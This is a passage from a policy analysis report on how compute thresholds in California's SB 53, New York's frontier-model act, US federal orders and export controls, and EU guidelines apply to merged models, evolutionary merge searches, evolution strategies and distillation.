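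The amended act differs from SB 53 in two other ways that affect merges. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model merged elsewhere could therefore be covered when someone runs it in New York, although only frontier developers would have duties. The act also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. A laboratory at such a university that merges its own large models for research would have no duties under New York's act, but could have them under SB 53, which has no comparable exemption.

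### Large developers and enforcement

Both states place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California's Legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

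The revenue does not have to come from AI. *More on SB 53* cites the NAICS Association's figure that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. If other people's training counted towards the definition of a frontier developer, any of these companies could become a large frontier developer by merging the two open models in the example. On the narrow reading, a bank or retailer that merged them would have no duties. *More on SB 53* predicts that many large companies will customise other people's models and that California will eventually regulate them as well. Cooley is more cautious about current law and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's act applies to them.

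A small frontier developer still has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. According to the law firm Goodwin, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. New York's act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also only from large developers. A hobbyist who merged two downloaded models would therefore not face these penalties, even if a court decided they were a frontier developer.

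New York built its enforcement system during 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the new oversight office had made its first full-time hire. The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure is missing. A company that qualifies as a large developer only because of how a merged model's compute is counted would therefore need to know its status by then.

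### Who can settle the open questions

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, and must complete the first review by 1 January 2027. The reviews could address both how to count a merged model's training compute and whether the person who merged it counts as a frontier developer or large frontier developer. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

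The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. Until lawmakers amend the law, the outcome of a dispute over a merge would depend on how a court interprets the current text.

New York's office has more freedom because it can adopt rules to implement the act. It could use them to clarify whether a merge is a "material modification" and how to count parents that share a base. But it probably could not classify someone who used almost no compute as a frontier developer, because the act itself requires that the person has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount. The office can propose a change to that requirement in the annual reports it must send to the governor and legislature from 2028.

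## United States federal reporting thresholds

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the federal government used a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order, a proposed reporting rule and an export control. None of them is in force as of December 2026. They remain useful for thinking about merged models because the order applied the threshold to a model, the proposed rule to a training run and the export control to a set of weights.

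### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial testing. These were broadly capable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose serious security risks. Until the Secretary set more detailed criteria, the reporting requirement applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

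The order does not mention fine-tuning, earlier training runs or reused weights. Suppose a company merges two downloaded models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, as the outsider does in the SB 53 examples. The order covers the merged model only if the parents' training compute counts toward its total.

Counting the parent models' training compute is the better reading, though the order's wording supports it only weakly. Most people would say that a fine-tuned copy of a 2 × 10^26-operation model "was trained using" at least 2 × 10^26 operations, no matter who fine-tuned it. The same reasoning extends easily to a merge, whose weights also come from earlier training runs. But the order, unlike SB 53, does not expressly include the original training run.

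The order was also less protective of people who build on other companies' models. It required reports from "companies developing" a covered model, whether or not they had used the computing power themselves. On the broad reading, the company in the example would have had to report its merge. A lone hobbyist probably would not have had to, because the model-reporting clause refers only to companies, while the next clause, on large computing clusters, refers to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities".

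A second threshold, of 10^23 operations, applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA. Merging makes the word "primarily" hard to apply. If a developer merges a biological model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations and a language model trained with 5 × 10^24, text accounts for most of the combined training compute. The higher threshold of 10^26 would seem to apply, even if the merged model kept the biological model's abilities.

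The order used a different trigger for cloud services. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services for a large "training run". The run had to involve a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26. A merge uses so little computation that a cloud company would have had no reason to notice or report it.

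President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The 2024 proposal and its definition of a training run

The Commerce Department first carried out the order by sending a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. It then proposed a permanent system, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Americans and American organisations would have had to notify the department every quarter if they were conducting a sufficiently large training run or planned one within six months.

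The trigger was "conducting any AI model training run" with more than 10^26 operations. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave techniques used in pre-training and fine-tuning as examples.

An ordinary merge does not fit this definition, because averaging, task arithmetic and TIES compute new weights from old ones without training on data. Some merging methods do use data, for instance to learn how much of each parent to use in each layer. That step is arguably a very small training run.

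The parents' training runs would not make a merge reportable under the proposal either, because its threshold applied to each run separately. Suppose a laboratory merged two models that it had trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each. The executive order would plausibly have covered the merge. Under the proposal, the laboratory would have had nothing to report, because each run was below the threshold and the merge itself involved only arithmetic on the models' weights.

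To cover the laboratory's merge, the department would have needed to make combining models a separate reportable activity. Changing the counting method would not have been enough, because all four rules for counting a merged model's compute produce a total for a model, which the proposal did not require.

The definition is also unclear about where one run ends and another begins. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the two stages could count as a single "process" of 1.1 × 10^26 operations or as two smaller ones. A trigger based on the model avoids this problem because it adds the stages together.

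Because companies plan very large training runs in advance, a reporting trigger based on runs could have let the government learn of a model before it existed. It would also have covered runs that failed or produced models that nobody released. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology companies, exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

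A merge could not have triggered a notification by itself, but a company might still have had to describe one after notifying the department of a training run. The department would have followed up with questions about the company's work on "training, developing, or producing" dual-use foundation models, its weights and its test results. These topics were not limited to the run that prompted the notification, so a company that reported a 2 × 10^26 run might also have had to describe a powerful merged model.

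The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded the order that required one, and the proposed rule is not binding. The proposal's legal authority, the Defense Production Act, did not depend on the order, so a later administration could use that law to propose a similar rule.

### The 2025 export control on model weights

The third text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), regulated the movement of weights. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, created a worldwide licence requirement for the unpublished "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. A licence exception covered recipients in the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories, subject to security conditions for some transfers.

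This was the most detailed of the three federal texts on how to count compute. It included pre-training and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning", and its worked example produced the usual 6PD formula.

It was also the only one to address shared ancestors. A technical note on models that generate training data for other models states that no training operation "should be counted more than once". In the note's example, model A generates training data for B and C, which both generate training data for D, and D's total includes A's training only once. This is the same principle as the each-run-once rule. The example covers only ancestors that supply data, but it would be strange to count a shared ancestor twice because it supplies weights instead.

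The same note also includes a version of the largest-parent rule. If several unpublished models generated a substantial share of the data, only the one trained with the most compute counted.

The rule defined parameters as "any value learned during training", and averaged weights probably meet that definition. Stacking copies learned values unchanged, so a stack clearly contains parameters. Averaging produces numbers that no training run produced, so one could argue that they fall outside the definition. But then an owner could free a controlled model from the rule by averaging it with an earlier checkpoint of itself, which cannot be what the bureau intended. A note on models made abroad also suggests that averages are covered. Under that note, weights stay controlled after someone modifies them through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Quantization means storing weights with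 less precision, and like averaging, it can be done by arithmetic alone.

**Merges made abroad.** For models made outside the United States, the rule applied only if a facility using certain advanced chips under American export controls had produced the weights. It's unclear how this applies when someone uses an ordinary computer to merge two foreign models from such a facility, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Neither parent is controlled, and the rule doesn't cover the machine that produced the merged weights. If "produced" includes the parents' training, the control applies. The bureau explained that a controlled foreign model would stay controlled after further training on ordinary hardware, but it did not consider models that first reached 10^26 operations through a merge.

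### The allowance for models built on published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published models because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because people often need to train open models further for their own purposes, it also exempted models derived from published ones, unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of a benchmark figure.

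The benchmark was the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. *The Parting Blow*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes it more simply as the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The two figures differ if that model's developer trained it inefficiently. Either way, the allowance was the same for every developer, whatever model it started from, unlike the European one-third test, which depends on the model being modified.

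Suppose the most advanced published model took 8 × 10^25 operations and nobody could match it with fewer. Twenty-five per cent of that is 2 × 10^25, so the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 applies. Two teams at one company each train a copy of the model with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, keep the weights private and then merge the two copies. Each parent's total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If each run is counted once, the merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, of which 3 × 10^25 is additional training. That puts it above the threshold and outside the exemption. The company would have needed a licence or a licence exception to export the merged model, but could have exported either parent freely.

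If each team used 1.1 × 10^25 operations for further training, the merged model's total would be 1.02 × 10^26 operations, of which 2.2 × 10^25 would be additional training. The exemption would then cover the model under the limit in the regulation, but not under the 2 × 10^25 limit in the bureau's introduction to the rule. The regulation's text would normally prevail over the introduction.

The result also depends on whether the teams publish their models before the merge. If they do, the merged model derives from two published models with no additional training, so the exemption applies, even though the weights are the same either way. Each publication in effect resets the count of additional training to zero. This makes sense for a rule about secrecy, since anyone abroad could download the two parents and average them.

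The rule is harder to apply when a published model is merged with a private one. Suppose a company merges two such models, each trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations. The result derives from a published model, but it is unclear whether the private model's training counts as "additional". If it does, it is far above the limit and the merged weights need a licence. Otherwise, even a private model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would become exempt once its owner merged it with any published model. The first interpretation is therefore much more plausible, even though the private model's training was not performed on the published one.

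The allowance would have grown as published models improved. With a benchmark of 2 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 5 × 10^25, enough to exempt the merge of the two teams' models. A separate exemption would also have covered the merge, because the rule did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the benchmark. The benchmark measured the compute needed to match the best published model from scratch, so a very good merge could in principle have raised it for everyone while using almost no compute.

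None of this affected an export, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. It also told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which reported both decisions. The formal repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026.

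### The federal position in December 2026

The main federal order on advanced models now selects them by capability. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks companies to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The order told agencies to define these models by 1 August 2026 using a classified set of tests of cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service explained in July. Participation is voluntary, and the research service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

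Under a capability test, the compute used to train a merged model's parents is irrelevant. A merge with strong hacking skills could qualify even if its whole lineage took 10^24 operations, while a mediocre merge of ten large models would not. Compute can be estimated from records, but people outside the government cannot run a classified test, so someone who merges two downloaded models would have little way of knowing whether the result qualifies.

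The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty that could depend on how a merged model's training compute is counted. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

The November chip rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It does not refer to the compute behind a particular model. A Treasury Department rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, which took effect in January 2025, does refer to training compute, but its duties apply to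 investors.

The three federal thresholds that would have required developers to report a model, or exporters to seek a licence for one, are gone. Executive Order 14409 did not replace them with another compute figure. California's Department of Technology therefore has no federal compute threshold for frontier models to follow when it reviews SB 53's definitions.

### One merge under four triggers

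The federal texts and SB 53 together contain four possible triggers: a run, a model, a developer and a set of weights. The table applies them to three situations, using the broad reading of "trained using" for the executive order. The parent models are unrelated and each was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, so the total for a model merged from two of them is 1.2 × 10^26.

| Trigger | Outside company merges two published models | Laboratory merges two private models it trained | Customer buys the laboratory's merged weights and sends them abroad |
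|---|---|---|---|
| Run (2024 proposal) | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Model (Executive Order 14110) | Company reports to the government | Laboratory reports to the government | No duty |
| Developer (SB 53) | Probably no duty | Probably publishes a report on release | No duty |
| Weights (2025 export control) | No licence needed | Licence or exception needed to export | Licence or exception needed |

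The laboratory's merge gets a different answer in every row, although the threshold is always 10^26 operations. A legislature that copies this number from an existing law has therefore decided very little about merged models. It must also specify whose operations count toward the total and, separately, who must act once the total crosses the threshold. The executive order named the companies that had to report but did not settle how to count operations. SB 53 provides more guidance on counting but makes nobody responsible for an outsider's merge.

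Whether a threshold applies to training runs or to models also affects when a duty begins. A threshold on runs can take effect months before a model exists, which suits a government that wants early warning, but merging smaller models involves no run large enough to trigger it. A threshold on models can apply as soon as somebody makes the merge, but that person must know how much compute was used to train the parent models, which is often difficult to find out for downloaded models.

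A trigger on weights applies later still, when somebody moves the file. Its advantage is that it also covers a new owner of the weights, on whom the other three triggers impose no duty (the table's last column). But people who merge models usually start from published weights, and the 2025 rule exempted most of the models they could make from those weights.

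## Compute spent searching for a good merge

The worked examples so far count no compute for a merge, which is accurate for the arithmetic but leaves out the work of choosing the proportions. A poor choice can produce a useless model. Developers can leave this choice to a program that builds hundreds or thousands of candidate merges, tests each one and keeps the best. The testing takes far more compute than the merging. Whether the testing counts as training compute depends on whether it is treated as measuring a model or improving one, a distinction that none of the laws defines clearly.

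### How evolutionary merging works

The best-known method, evolutionary merging, represents the merging recipe as a short list of numbers, such as each parent model's share of the mix. A program proposes several recipes, builds a candidate model from each, and scores the candidates' answers to a fixed set of questions. It then proposes new recipes close to the ones that scored well, and repeats this until it reaches a set number of candidates. The search uses only the scores, so there is no backward pass.

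The method comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) set out to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They merged three models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. The recipe had two numbers for each model, its weight in the mix and how many of its differences from Mistral-7B to keep.

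They adjusted these six numbers with an algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws recipes at random from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution after each round to favour the better ones. With six numbers, their settings give nine candidates per round, so the 1,000 candidates took about 111 rounds. Each candidate answered 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese, and the most accurate one became the final model.

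On 250 separate problems, the three parents scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 52.0 per cent. Akiba and colleagues also merged the same parents by the same method using common settings and no search, and that model scored 35.2 per cent. The search therefore accounts for about 17 of the 22 points that the merged model gained over its best parent, although a skilled person might have found settings better than the common ones by hand.

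The researchers also searched for a good order in which to stack layers. The program listed two parents' combined 64 layers three times and chose which of the 192 entries to include. It also set scaling factors that adjust the signal passing from one layer to another. The search tested 12,800 candidates, in 100 rounds of 128, on 200 problems at a time. The model made by stacking the Japanese parent with a mathematics parent scored 36.4 per cent, and the one made by stacking it with the earlier merged model scored 55.2 per cent.

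### Cheaper and more flexible searches

Most later work tries to reduce the compute used for scoring. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) tried only 175 candidates and tested each on only 20 to 100 questions. They then estimated each candidate's score on the full set with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each question. On a single consumer graphics card, their searches took 10 to 21 hours, compared with an estimated 62 days for Akiba and colleagues' 1,000 candidates.

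Searching with fewer questions produced weaker models. In tests by Mencattini and colleagues, the model from the original search scored 49 per cent, while theirs scored 42 per cent with 100 questions per candidate and 34 per cent with 20. They say their method needs 50 times less computation, which is roughly the saving to expect with 100 questions, because the search then needs 17,500 answers instead of about a million.

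*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) explains that when a search tests recipes on only a few questions, some may do well only on those questions. Its method finds several good recipes with a small set of questions, then tests each of them once on the full set at the end. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a search that builds no models in its first phase. It ranks recipes with a substitute score that takes little compute, then builds and tests only a few finalists. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next recipe. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), it needs markedly fewer candidates than evolutionary methods, particularly when only the mixing proportions vary.

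Sakana AI has instead made the search more flexible. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced M2N2, which keeps a collection of models and repeatedly merges two of them. The program picks a random point in the list of weights and mixes the two models in one proportion before that point and in the reverse proportion after it. If the new model beats the worst one in the collection, it joins the collection and can be used in later merges.

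M2N2 and CMA-ES were each used to merge a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with one trained to carry out tasks such as online shopping. The parent models averaged 37.1 and 47.6 across a mathematics test and a shopping test. After 1,000 evaluations, the merged model averaged 63.5 with M2N2 and 49.1 with CMA-ES. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) builds on M2N2 and adds a reward for models with more weights equal to zero.

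### What a search costs

Suppose each candidate has 7 billion parameters and generates 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The forward-pass formula gives 2 × (7 × 10^9) × 500,000 = 7 × 10^15 FLOP to score one candidate, and 7 × 10^18 FLOP to score 1,000. Mencattini and colleagues' estimate for the original search is similar, at about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

| Search | Candidates | Questions per candidate | Compute for scoring |
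|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, proportions | 1,000 | 1,069 | about 4 × 10^18 |
| Akiba and colleagues, layer order | 12,800 | 200 | about 2.6 × 10^19 |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 to 100 | about 7.7 × 10^16 |
| M2N2, language models | 1,000 | 1,319 problems and 100 shopping tasks | up to about 1.7 × 10^20 |

The first and third figures are Mencattini and colleagues' estimates. The second assumes answers of 500 tokens and candidates with 10 billion parameters, the size of the final stacked model. The last is based on hardware use. Abrantes and colleagues ran each search on four H100 chips for about a day, and the figure assumes the peak speed and 50 per cent utilisation from one of the European Commission's examples.

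The last figure is probably much too high. Models generate one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If the original search took 4 × 10^18 FLOP and would take 62 days on one consumer card, the card would be running at less than 1 per cent of its peak speed. A provider who assumed 50 per cent utilisation would overstate the search's compute more than fiftyfold, far outside the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

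All of these searches use far less compute than the parents' training. Training the example parent took 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the European threshold for a significant modification is a third of that, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A search would have to score about 16 million candidates to use that much, which would take one consumer graphics card about 2,700 years at the speed Mencattini and colleagues measured.

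The same comparison works for models of any size. Scoring takes about 2P FLOP per token and training takes about 6P, so a search uses a third of a parent's training compute once the candidates have processed as many tokens as that parent was trained on. For the example parent, that is 8 trillion tokens, or 16 million candidates with 500,000 tokens each. If each answer included 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the search would use a third of the parent's training compute after about 400,000 candidates.

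A small amount of compute can still have a large effect. Akiba and colleagues' Japanese parent model came from one trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The search used about a thousandth of that and raised the merged model's score by 17 points over the version with standard settings. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly argues that some training techniques turn compute into capabilities much more efficiently than others.

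### Measuring a model or choosing one

The European guidelines do not mention merge searches, so whether a search's compute counts depends on their general rules. Under paragraph 119, the total for the 10^25 FLOP threshold includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The compute for Akiba and colleagues' search fits that description, because merging the same parents without the search produced a much weaker model.

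Paragraph 120 supports counting the compute spent on candidates that the program rejected. It concerns synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because that compute "was necessary to create the selected 10". Scoring 1,000 candidates is likewise necessary to find the best one. The comparison is not exact, because paragraph 120 covers text that a model later trains on, whereas a merge search only scores the candidates' answers and does not train on them.

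Paragraph 122 is the main basis for leaving the search out of the count. It excludes "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities" and gives model evaluations as an example. The exclusion covers evaluations because they only measure a model. Scoring a candidate merge on mathematics problems looks just like an evaluation, but the scores also determine which model the developer releases.

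Akiba and colleagues used one set of problems for diagnosis and another for selection. The test on the 250 final problems was purely diagnostic, because the released weights would have been the same without it. The program needed scores on the other 1,069 problems to choose those weights, so the exclusion does not fit that scoring.

Paragraph 122 also excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples include exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. The 999 rejected candidates resemble failed experiments in that the developer discards their weights, but the program uses their scores to propose later recipes, which doesn't require a human to learn anything. The exclusion fits much better if the developer abandons the whole search and uses none of its results.

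It is less clear whether the compute counts when a person does the searching. Suppose someone tries ten recipes, looks at the scores and releases the best model. The compute helped partly through a human's judgement, so the exclusion might apply, but it would be strange to exclude compute that would count if a program had done the same thing. Paragraph 120 counts rejected samples regardless of who selected the good ones, and the same approach makes sense here. The exclusion fits better when someone learns a general lesson from a few trial merges, such as which method works well, and applies it to a different model.

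Counting the compute spent on merge searches would also affect ordinary training. Developers often release whichever checkpoint scores best, and they run the same training several times with different settings. Akiba and colleagues tried three learning rates when they fine-tuned the parent models for comparison, and reported the best result. If compute counts because it was used to select a model, the unsuccessful runs should arguably count too. A provider could reasonably object that the European Commission meant to exclude such routine work when it excluded evaluations and experiments. The better reading still includes a search whose scores determine the released weights, but the guidelines do not settle the matter.

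*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a broader definition of development that includes testing as well as data curation and training. Nobody would then have to decide whether a test was for diagnosis or selection. But safety tests would also add to a model's compute count, so a developer near a threshold could cross it by testing more thoroughly, which the Commission's exclusion prevents.

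The guidelines also count some inference, which means running a model without training it. Paragraph 120 explicitly includes the forward passes that generate private synthetic training data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the existing thresholds, including the EU's, as "silent" on inference. This is largely true of inference by users after release, but too broad for inference during development.

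### Whether scoring directly updates a model

The guidelines use a narrower count for the 10^23 FLOP threshold, and for the one-third test when the original model has no systemic risk. This count includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a search for a good merge can count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold without counting towards the 10^23 one.

When Akiba and colleagues searched for good proportions, the program updated the six numbers in the recipe, none of which is a parameter of the merged model. It built each candidate from the same three parents and never changed a candidate after scoring it. However, the forward pass in ordinary training does not change any weights either, and its 2P FLOP per token are part of the usual 6P.

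In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes only forward passes, but training then uses them in a backward pass that changes the weights. The answers resemble the private synthetic data in paragraph 120 and contribute to the model's capabilities, so the compute used to generate them belongs in the cumulative count.

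The annex to the guidelines never names reinforcement learning, but paragraph 122 lets providers leave out the compute for training reward models and value functions, which many reinforcement learning methods use to score answers or predict scores. There would be little reason to exclude these models if the rest of the process were already outside the count. It is uncertain whether writing the answers contributes "directly" to an update and so also belongs in the narrower count, because the update cannot happen without the answers but writing them comes one step earlier.

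**Evolution strategies.** Evolution strategies change a model's weights without any backward pass. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters this way. In every round, they made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then shifted the original's weights towards the noise patterns that scored above average and away from the others.

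The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 55.1. Qiu and colleagues describe this kind of fine-tuning as "based on inference", because all the work apart from the noise and the final arithmetic is running the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies the method to a task whose score depends on two separate responses, the model's answer and its statement about whether it knows the answer.

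Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) went further in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, training a language model from random weights this way with up to 1,048,576 noisy copies per round. Its prediction error on test data was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model of a different design trained with backward passes. If forward passes for scoring never counted, this model's only training compute would be the arithmetic that applied the updates. The absence of a backward pass therefore cannot distinguish inference from training. In an evolution strategy, each score directly determines how far the weights move, so the scoring belongs even in the narrower count.

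That conclusion makes merge searches harder to dismiss, because CMA-ES is an evolution strategy. An evolution strategy that scores 30 noisy copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 answers each, for 33 rounds, takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Scoring 1,000 merges takes the same amount, and the computation is nearly the same. But an evolution strategy like Qiu and colleagues' can adjust every weight independently, while the merge search adjusts only a few proportions.

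M2N2 falls between the two, since each successful merge becomes material for later ones. Abrantes and colleagues also used it to evolve a small image classifier from scratch, repeatedly merging randomly initialised networks of 19,210 parameters and adding random noise to the weights. They called this training, which seems right. They left out the noise when merging language models because random changes work poorly on large models.

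The narrower count should probably exclude a search that only sets the proportions of a merge, because the search chooses among models that the parents and the merging method already define and does not update any of them. The count should include an evolution strategy that changes the weights themselves. The layer-order search combines selection of layers with adjustment of scaling factors, which are new numbers that neither parent contained and that the program adjusted using data. Removing these factors from the final 10-billion-parameter model reduced its performance by more than 20 per cent. M2N2's merges of language models are the hardest to classify, because the weights change cumulatively from round to round but only by mixing existing ones.

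### The American definitions

SB 53's clause on counting compute does not require compute to contribute directly to parameter updates, and it does not exclude evaluations. If a merge is a material modification, the compute used to score candidate proportions plausibly counts toward that modification, but compute used to test the finished merge does not. The clause names reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and an evolution strategy that adjusts a finished model's weights is a form of fine-tuning.

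A search could also affect who counts as a frontier developer. Someone who only averages two downloaded models has probably not trained anything, but someone who runs a thousand-candidate search would find that harder to argue. But the search in the example used 7 × 10^18 operations, about one fourteen-millionth of the 10^26 that the definition also requires, so it would not make anyone a frontier developer on its own. The result is the same under New York's definitions.

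The definition of a training run that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 required a model to learn from data but did not mention parameter updates, so it fits a merge search better than the EU's narrower count does. The 1,069 mathematics problems are data, and the program uses them to find a better model, though one could object that each candidate stays fixed and only the merge recipe improves. An evolution strategy clearly meets the definition, because the model's own weights change in response to data. But the proposal covered only runs of more than 10^26 operations, and a search with 7-billion-parameter candidates would need to score about 14 billion of them to reach that.

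| Compute | EU count for 10^25 | EU count for 10^23 | SB 53 count | 2024 federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | No | No | No | No |
| Scoring merges to choose proportions | Probably | Probably not | Probably, if merging is a material modification | Arguably |
| Writing answers for reinforcement learning | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring noisy copies in an evolution strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

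### When the answer changes a legal result

Inference is best treated as part of training when its results determine the released weights. The EU's cumulative count should include inference if its scores are used to select those weights. The narrower count includes it only if the scores or answers are used to change the weights themselves.

For published merge searches, how the search compute is classified makes no practical difference. Adding 7 × 10^18 FLOP to the 7 × 10^24 FLOP merged model from the earlier examples raises its total by one part in a million, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the parents' compute. Under the new-training-only rule, the search would make up almost all of the merged model's count, but that count would still be less than a ten-thousandth of 10^23 FLOP.

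Whether scoring counts can matter when forward passes make up much of the work. Suppose an outsider fine-tunes the 5 × 10^24 FLOP base model with an evolution strategy that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than any published experiment. If scoring counts, the modification uses 40 per cent of the original model's compute. This exceeds the one-third threshold, which indicates that the outsider has become a provider. If scoring does not count, the modification's compute is close to zero, although the outsider may have changed the model as much as ordinary fine-tuning would.

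Reinforcement learning could change a result much sooner, because companies already use it on their largest models. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses reinforcement learning, training on one in four of the answers the model generates. Training on one token takes 6P FLOP, and generating four tokens for each one used in training takes 8P. If the training passes take 10^24 FLOP, generating the answers takes about 1.3 × 10^24. The total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the generated answers and 1.08 × 10^25 with them, so counting them puts the model over the systemic-risk threshold.

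## Distillation, synthetic data and model expansion

Besides merging models, developers train new models on the outputs of older ones, and they enlarge, shrink or convert finished networks. Two of these methods can produce models of similar ability from the same parent models, yet under the EU's rules one model's training compute can be more than ten times the other's. The count depends mainly on whether the new model uses the parent models' weights or only their outputs.

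### How the techniques work

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher, which the EU guidelines call the parent model). Ordinary training compares a model's prediction with the token that comes next in the text. One form of distillation compares the student's prediction with the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which also show what other tokens would have fitted.

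In another form of distillation, the teacher model generates answers or documents, and the student model trains on this synthetic data as it would on any other text. Neither form copies the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different size and architecture. In the second form, the developer may need only paid access to the teacher's answers.

The other techniques, including weight initialisation, reuse the parent's weights. Expansion adds layers to a trained model or widens existing ones, often by copying weights, and then trains the larger network. SOLAR-10.7B, which was built by stacking layers, is an example.

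A developer can also turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying part of each layer several times to make the "experts", adding a small component that sends each token to a few of them, and training the result so that the copies specialise. Pruning removes weights or whole layers that contribute little, and developers often follow it with some training to recover lost performance. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and often needs no training.

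### What counts in the EU

The table applies the guidelines' rules for the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

| Technique | What the new model receives | Parent's training compute | Other compute that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight initialisation | Weights | Counts | New training |
| Expansion | Weights, some of them copied | Counts | Training the larger network |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | Copied weights | Counts | Further training |
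| Pruning | Some of the weights | Counts | Repair training |
| Quantisation | Less precise weights | Counts | Usually almost none |
| Distillation | Outputs | Does not count | Student's training, and generating any non-public outputs |
| Non-public synthetic data | Data | Probably does not count | Generating the data, and training on it |
| Public synthetic data | Data | Probably does not count | Training on the data |

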